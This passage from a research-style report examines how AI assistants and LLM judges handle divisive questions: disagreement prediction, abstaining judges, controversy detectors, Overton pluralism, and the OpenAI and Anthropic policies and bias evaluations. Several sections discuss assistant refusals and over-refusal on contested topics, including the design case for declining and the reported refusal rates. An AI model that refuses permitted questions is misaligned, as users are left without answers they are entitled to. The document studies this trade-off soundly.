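Lail tested the method on 3,113 natural language inference pairs with 100 annotators each. Sending the method's top 10% of items to people removed 15.0 units of error in the predicted label distributions, compared with 8.2 when choosing items by entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so most of the benefit came from counting labels. The data contained no comparisons between assistant answers.

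The judge's stated confidence was unreliable. In a separate test, the judge predicted rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, but 15 when the description was so informative that its predictions were almost exactly right.

Lail recommends escalating cases where the judge lacks knowledge, not cases where experts disagree. That is a sensible way to spend a labelling budget. But a developer who wants the assistant to treat divisive prompts differently still needs the estimate of disagreement, as a separate trigger for a different response.

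### Judges that abstain

Developers also use language models as judges to compare finished assistants. An ideal judge would declare more ties when people disagree about which answer is better, but Zhang and colleagues found that a widely used judging prompt picked a winner on 76.0% of MultiPref pairs where people strongly disagreed, compared with 73.1% of pairs where they agreed. They also examined the 50 prompts in the WildBench benchmark that their reward model ranked as most divisive. In 42% of these, some answers complied with a request and others refused, and the benchmark's judge always favored compliance. Six prompts were unclear and had an answer that asked the user for clarification, and that answer lost in five of the six cases. An assistant that deliberately refuses or asks questions in disputed cases would therefore score lower.

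In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), a cheap model compares the two answers first. If its confidence is too low, the system passes the pair to a stronger model. If even the strongest model's confidence is too low, the system abstains from choosing.

The system chooses the confidence thresholds using about 500 human-labelled pairs. Suppose a judge is at least 90% confident on 200 of them and disagrees with the human label on 12, an error rate of 6%. With 90% certainty, the true rate is below an upper bound of about 9%. If the developer accepts 10% error, this threshold passes, and the system tries a lower one to cover more pairs. It stops before the upper bound exceeds 10%. As with conformal prediction, new pairs must come from the same source as the labelled ones.

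One method estimates confidence by showing the model five sets of labelled examples, each from a different annotator, and averaging its five predictions. On a set of assistant answers, this raised GPT-4's AUROC for telling its correct judgements from its mistakes from 0.642 to 0.723. The same procedure with random labels on the examples reached 0.705, so most of the gain did not come from imitating real annotators.

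GPT-4 matched people's choices about 78% of the time when it judged every pair of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare assistants. With a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' system judged 63.2% of pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random divisions of the data. GPT-4 made only 17.5% of those judgements, and cheaper models made the rest.

The system also tended to abstain on pairs that people disagreed about. Jung and colleagues collected three to five new human labels per pair and measured the share that matched the most common label. That share averaged 81.5% on pairs where the system abstained and 90.2% on pairs it judged. The difference is larger than it looks, because with so few labels even an evenly split population would average between 69% and 75%. But people must have clearly preferred one answer in many of the pairs the system abstained on.

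A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) addresses this by asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results. If a judge gives A a 90% chance when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, the average is 60% and the judge is likely to abstain. A judge that gives A 60% in both orders produces the same average, so the average alone does not show whether the pair is close or the judge is biased.

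Their threshold depends on a total. With a 10% error limit, each correct judgement on the calibration pairs subtracts 0.1, each mistake adds 0.9, and the total must end at −1 or lower. A judge that accepts 300 pairs with 29 mistakes just passes, and one with 30 mistakes fails. In tests, 9.7% to 9.9% of accepted judgements were wrong. The tests excluded ties, which removed many of the pairs where people saw little difference. When Jung and colleagues used a benchmark that included ties, GPT-4 matched people only 63.2% of the time without abstaining.

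For prompts with more than two answers, *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) proposes that the judge return a shortlist likely to contain the answer people prefer, and name a single winner only if that answer passes a further test. A reviewer would then see which answers are still candidates.

Whether these judges abstain on divided pairs depends partly on the human labels used to set their thresholds. If the labels are majority choices, a judge that predicts the majority perfectly is never wrong on a pair that splits people six to four, so its error rate gives no reason for it to abstain. If each label is one random person's choice, as in the Chatbot Arena data, the same judge is wrong 40% of the time on such pairs. Even then, the threshold limits only the average error. If people agree with the judge 95% of the time on four-fifths of the accepted pairs and 60% of the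 time on the rest, overall agreement is 88%, so the system meets an 85% target while judging many divided pairs. A developer who wants those pairs set aside needs to limit the predicted disagreement on each pair as well as the judge's average error.

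## How assistants should answer questions that divide people

A moderator can ask a colleague about a disputed comment, but an assistant usually has to answer within seconds, without a reviewer to consult. Suppose a user asks, "Should my country abolish the death penalty?" Even with a perfect predictor, the developer would learn only that people will disagree about the answer. The assistant could then decline, hedge, set out several views, ask what the user wants, or take a position.

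### Five ways to answer

| Response | A possible reply about the death penalty |
|---|---|
| Decline | "I don't discuss the death penalty." |
| Hedge | "There are good reasons to abolish it, but many people disagree." |
| Set out several views | "Opponents point to wrongful convictions. Supporters believe that some murderers deserve to die. Researchers dispute whether executions deter murder." |
| Ask | "Are you deciding how to vote, or do you need arguments for an essay?" |
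| Take a position | "Yes. Courts make mistakes, and nobody can reverse an execution." |

Declining makes most sense when the question has nothing to do with the product. A bank gains little if its customer service assistant discusses the death penalty, and one careless reply could offend thousands of customers. *DELPHI* (Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a dataset of controversial questions, notes that refusing is not necessarily a worse design than giving biased or provocative answers. But it points out that frequent refusals leave users without a meaningful answer to important questions, and people expect a general assistant to answer such questions.

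A hedge takes one sentence and tells users that the question is disputed, which some may not have known. It suits someone who asked in passing. But the hedge in the table gives no reasons on either side, and users will learn to ignore hedges if an assistant adds one to every answer.

Setting out several views lets users weigh the reasons themselves. This matters more for an assistant than for a newspaper columnist because so many people use the same assistant. If a million people asked about the death penalty and a one-sided answer changed the minds of 2%, it would move 20,000 people in the same direction. The drawbacks of setting out several views are longer answers and the need to choose which views to include.

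Asking a clarifying question is best when the right answer depends on something only the user knows. For example, a voter may want to hear both sides, while a student assigned to defend abolition needs arguments for one. Zhang and colleagues studied comparisons of assistant answers and found that about a fifth of the pairs that divided annotators had a prompt people could interpret in several ways. A short question could resolve many of those cases. If the user has already asked for a verdict, a question only delays the answer.

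The best case for taking a position is that the user asked for one. A definite answer with reasons gives people something to test, and they can challenge a stated opinion more easily than one hidden in the choice of facts. An assistant can also set out the main views and then offer a tentative verdict if the user still wants one.

### Disagreement and open evidence

The question about the death penalty contains at least three smaller ones. One is whether courts have sentenced innocent people to death, which is a matter of record. Another is whether executions deter murder, an empirical question that researchers still dispute. A third is whether a murderer can deserve to die, a moral question that crime statistics can't settle. An assistant that hedged equally on all three would mislead the user by implying that the wrongful convictions are in doubt.

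| | Little public dispute | Wide public dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence settles the question | Is the Earth flat? | Did humans evolve from other animals? |
| Evidence is open | How many species live in the deep sea? | Do executions deter murder? |
| Answer depends mainly on values | Is it ever okay to harm someone for no reason? | Should the state execute murderers? |

Evolution is the hard case for any trigger based on disagreement. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of a model's answers on US political issues, uses a survey-based measure called contention. If p is the share of a population that takes one of two positions, contention is 4p(1 − p), which is twice the pairwise disagreement and reaches 1 at an even split. If 60% of the public accepts evolution and 60% supports the death penalty, both questions have a contention of 0.96, so a trigger based on contention alone would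 treat them the same way.

If a developer makes the assistant hedge whenever contention is at least 0.75, the assistant will stop giving a clear answer about a fact once only a quarter of the public rejects it (4 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.75). Anyone who wanted the assistant to cast doubt on a fact could then make it do so by persuading enough people to reject that fact.

For factual questions, the developer could instead measure disagreement among people who have studied the evidence. If 2% of biologists rejected evolution, contention among them would be about 0.08. The result depends on whom the developer counts as a specialist, and specialists are sometimes wrong, so the developer also needs to check the evidence behind their agreement. On moral questions, specialists have less authority, and the wider public's views matter more.

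When the public disagrees about a settled fact, the assistant should probably still give a clear answer, but then spend more time on the evidence and common reasons for doubt.

### Detecting divisive questions

A developer first needs to define "divisive". Sun and colleagues took questions from the question-and-answer website Quora and had annotators rate, on five-point scales, how likely each question was to provoke a strong emotional reaction from the general public and how likely people were to have diverse and opposing opinions on it. They classified a question as highly controversial if its average rating was at least 4 on both scales.

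"Does God exist?" is high on both scales. "What breed of dogs are most cheerful?" has no agreed answer but upsets few people, so it does not count as controversial. Neither scale measures the evidence, so a settled fact that many people angrily reject would count.

Five annotators rated each question, and 2,281 of the 29,201 questions met the standard. The annotators often disagreed about what would divide the public, with an alpha of only 0.35 on each scale. Their average ratings were steadier, at least for emotion. When the dataset contained two wordings of the same question, the average emotion ratings differed by less than one point in 85% of cases.

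Before annotation, Sun and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score every question from 1 to 5 for controversy and used the scores to select more of the questions likely to be controversial. The annotators did not see these scores, so their ratings can also be used to test how well GPT-3.5 detects controversial questions.

| GPT-3.5's score | Questions with this score in the full dataset | Share of annotated questions that were highly controversial |
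|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82,616 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 199,373 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 112,713 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 51,633 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 20,646 | 12.0% |

If these shares hold across the full dataset, it contains about 12,400 highly controversial questions. A developer who flagged only questions with a score of 5 would catch about a fifth of these. Flagging those with a score of 4 or 5 would catch about half, but only 9% of the roughly 72,000 flagged questions would be highly controversial. The score's AUROC would be about 0.75.

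These estimates are rough because the annotators found only 84 controversial questions among those with scores of 1 to 3. Many of the false alarms may also have just missed the strict cut-off. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5, but the low agreement among annotators would make even a good detector look inaccurate.

Other researchers define controversy differently. *Computational Controversy* (2017) tested whether crowd workers' idea of a controversy matched five features: strong emotions, opposing views, public discussion, many participants and long duration. A new dispute could divide people sharply without having lasted long. In *ControversialQA*, Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023) used votes from website users to identify the best and the most controversial answer to each of nearly 10,000 questions. They found no strong correlation between controversy and sentiment, so a filter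 for angry or offensive language would be a poor substitute for a controversy detector.

Classifiers can also learn to recognise subjects that are often controversial instead of controversy itself. *Controversy in Context* (2019) used the sentences in which a concept appeared to predict whether it was controversial, about as accurately as more complex systems. Many controversial concepts concern religion, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise religious topics, although accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers controlled for this. An assistant relying on a classifier with this flaw might treat "When did the Reformation begin?" like "Does God exist?", although only the second question needs special treatment.

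Whether a remark is controversial also depends on the setting. *Tartan* (2018) trained a classifier on four years of Reddit's controversy scores so that its conversational bot could change the subject when a conversation became heated. The classifier failed, mainly because controversy varied so much between topics. For example, praise for PlayStation might start an argument on a Nintendo forum but pass unnoticed elsewhere.

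Surveys avoid some of these problems because people report their own opinions, and a developer can calculate contention separately for each country. *Apolitical Intelligence?* gives the example of gun control, which is controversial in the United States but barely debated in Denmark. It also distinguishes contention from importance, the share of people who care about the issue. But most questions users ask have never appeared in a survey. Opinions also change, so Sun and colleagues suggest giving controversy labels an expiry date.

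### Covering the range of reasonable views

If an assistant sets out several views, the developer needs a standard for which ones to include. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) propose "Overton pluralism", named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable. They define the window for a question as the set of all reasonable answers to it. A response is Overton-pluralistic if it contains every answer in that set.

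They distinguish this from two other kinds of pluralism. A steerable model faithfully adopts a particular perspective, which is what the student who has to defend abolition would want. A distributional model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of people supported the death penalty, the model would support it in 60% of conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey, but each user would get only one side.

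*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the evaluation of Overton pluralism into two measures:

Coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

Validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

Suppose people support five views on a question, and an assistant's answer gives six views, including four of those five. Its coverage is 80% (four of the five supported views), and its validity is 67% (four of the six views it gives). If the assistant instead gives 20 views that include all five, coverage rises to 100% but validity falls to 25%. A developer who rewarded coverage alone would therefore encourage long answers full of views that almost nobody holds.

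Both measures depend on who decided which views people support or can defend. If only secular people compiled the list of views on the death penalty, the list might omit religious arguments for mercy, and an assistant that included them would score lower on validity. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests making this dependence explicit by using separate lists for different groups.

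*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two benchmarks from 2026 that build the list of views in different ways. Overton-Bench bases its measure of coverage on human judgements. PluralEval extracts individual opinions from natural crowd discussions, groups similar ones, and has a language model judge which groups an answer expresses. Crowd discussions can reveal views that researchers would overlook, but they also contain popular mistakes, so full coverage of a crowd's beliefs about evolution would include claims that the evidence rules out.

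Training can improve coverage of perspectives without making answers longer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with rewards for covering human perspectives and for not repeating them. They outperformed larger models that were only instructed to give several perspectives, and a system that combined answers from six models trained on different communities' texts. The larger models tended to write much longer answers. When the researchers removed the reward for avoiding repetition, coverage stayed about the same but the answers became much more repetitive. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded coverage on one benchmark, so that result also depends on which views it recognised.

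Older tests are now too easy to distinguish good models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether answers to their controversial questions were comprehensive. It judged 17% of answers from Dolly, a small open model, to be comprehensive, along with 90% of those from GPT-3.5 and 99% of its own. They also measured how often models acknowledged controversy by counting answers that began with "As an AI language model", which were 84% of GPT-3.5's answers and 47% of GPT-4's. That phrase does not indicate whether people disagree, so the lower figure does not mean that GPT-4 was worse at warning users about disagreement.

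### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI publishes rules for its assistants in the *Model Spec* (2025). Under the October 2025 version, assistants should by default give a balanced response to contested topics from an objective point of view. If a user asks for an argument from one side, such as an essay in favour of limiting city buildings to three storeys, the assistant should generally provide it.

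The rules strongly discourage assistants from declining to answer. OpenAI argues that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda" because it endorses the status quo. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents this openness as a matter of intellectual freedom. The assistant should also avoid false neutrality where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. For example, it should simply answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

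If a user insists on a verdict, the assistant may give one, but it should make clear that the verdict does not necessarily reflect OpenAI's opinion. In OpenAI's example, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin. This keeps the company out of the dispute but gives the user no reason to prefer either side. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models change the default. A business could instruct the assistant to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction.

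OpenAI updated its Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Such premises are common in divisive questions. For example, an assistant asked "Why did the government hide the proof that evolution is false?" should correct the premise before discussing opinions.

Anthropic describes similar rules for its assistant, Claude, in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Under these rules, Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions and should represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. If a user asks, Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. Customers who build their own products on Claude do not have to follow these standards.

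*Claude's Constitution*, a statement of Anthropic's aims, calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and counts them as violations of its honesty rules. Claude may still keep its opinion to itself. If asked about the death penalty, for example, it could openly decline to choose a side and explain the arguments, but it should not pretend that the evidence on wrongful convictions is unclear. The constitution also says Claude's stated confidence should match the evidence, even where official scientific bodies take a different position.

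Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes using a disagreement predictor to decide when an assistant should change how it answers. OpenAI's test is whether a valid opposing view exists, and Anthropic's is whether consensus is lacking. The assistant applies these tests itself, guided by its training and instructions. Either company may use disagreement scores internally, for example in the reward models that help train its assistants, but the published rules don't depend on these scores.

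This approach avoids the mistake of hedging whenever the public is divided, because a model can take evidence into account. However, outsiders cannot easily check which questions the model treats as open. A developer could publish a list of questions with survey results and expert opinion on each, and report which ones its assistant treats as open.

### How the companies test their assistants

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, whose wording ranges from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades the answers for political bias from 0 to 1, where lower is better, by checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing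 without good reason.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. The worst overall scores among those models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Neutral prompts produced little or no bias, while emotionally charged prompts produced moderate bias, with liberal ones having the largest effect. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero, so a small score does not necessarily mean that users would notice a fault.

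The company also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses to requests for things like recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of the political ones were biased.

Anthropic published its evaluation as the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against "woke AI", according to Fortune (2025). The evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing sides. For example, one prompt requests an essay defending Democratic healthcare policies and the other requests an essay defending Republican ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, with similar depth and strength of evidence.

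| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

These models date from 2025. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard instructions, which include the rules on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any instructions. This may partly explain GPT-5's lower score, although Gemini scored highest without them.

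The choice of grader also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar test, but two models can agree because they share a mistake. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked.

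Anthropic separately measured how often answers acknowledged opposing views. The highest rates were 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A higher rate is not always better, because many prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a joke, where a user may not want the other side. Refusal rates ranged from nearly zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Neither evaluation measures whether the model chose the right kind of response. A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally good essays for and against evolution, and it could lose marks for accurately presenting the evidence for evolution as strong and the evidence against it as weak.

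### How users respond

Users' reactions are another way to test these rules. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. With a small change to the prompt, many of the models gave more neutral answers, which more users trusted. This supports making balanced answers the default when developers want people with different politics to use the same assistant.

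However, higher trust does not show that an answer is more accurate or useful. Users may trust a neutral answer partly because it no longer contradicts them. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that the perceived legitimacy of a moderation decision depended more on whether people agreed with it than on who had made it. When the facts are settled, an answer that pleases everyone could leave some users with a false belief.

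Hall's results also don't show how users would react to hedging or refusal. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people one of the five responses to the same question, then measure trust, usefulness and any change in opinion. If trust ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, detecting a five-point difference between two responses would take about 400 people per response, or 2,000 in total. The experiment should include factual questions as well as moral ones, because changing someone's opinion is helpful if it corrects a mistake but may be harmful if the assistant has merely pushed its own values.

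### The charge of false balance

Critics of balanced answers argue that presenting two sides makes them look equally well supported. In a LessWrong discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, one commenter accused the first version of the Model Spec of "bothsidesism" and proposed separating facts from values. The objection is strongest for settled facts. If an assistant gave one paragraph to evolution and one to its critics, a reader unfamiliar with biology could reasonably conclude that biologists were evenly split.

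Defenders of pluralistic answers can reply that balance should apply only to reasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues include that limit in their definition, and OpenAI's rule against false neutrality has a similar effect. An assistant can also report how many people hold a view separately from how well the evidence supports it. For example, it could explain that many people reject evolution but the evidence for it is overwhelming.

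This reply works well for evolution and less well where people disagree about what is reasonable. Some opponents of the death penalty think no decent person could defend it, and some supporters think the same about abolition. A developer who excluded either view would be taking a side. Separating facts from values reduces the number of such decisions because evidence can rule out false claims, but evidence cannot determine which moral views belong in the answer. For moral questions that divide informed people, including too many views is usually the smaller mistake, since users can reject a view they have read but may never learn of one the assistant left out.

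Developers could test for false balance. OpenAI requires that the facts in an answer not change with how a user phrases an objective question. An evaluation could ask about evolution in both friendly and hostile terms and check that the assistant makes the same factual claims each time. It could do the same with the death penalty, where the facts about wrongful convictions should stay fixed while the moral arguments vary with what the user asks for.
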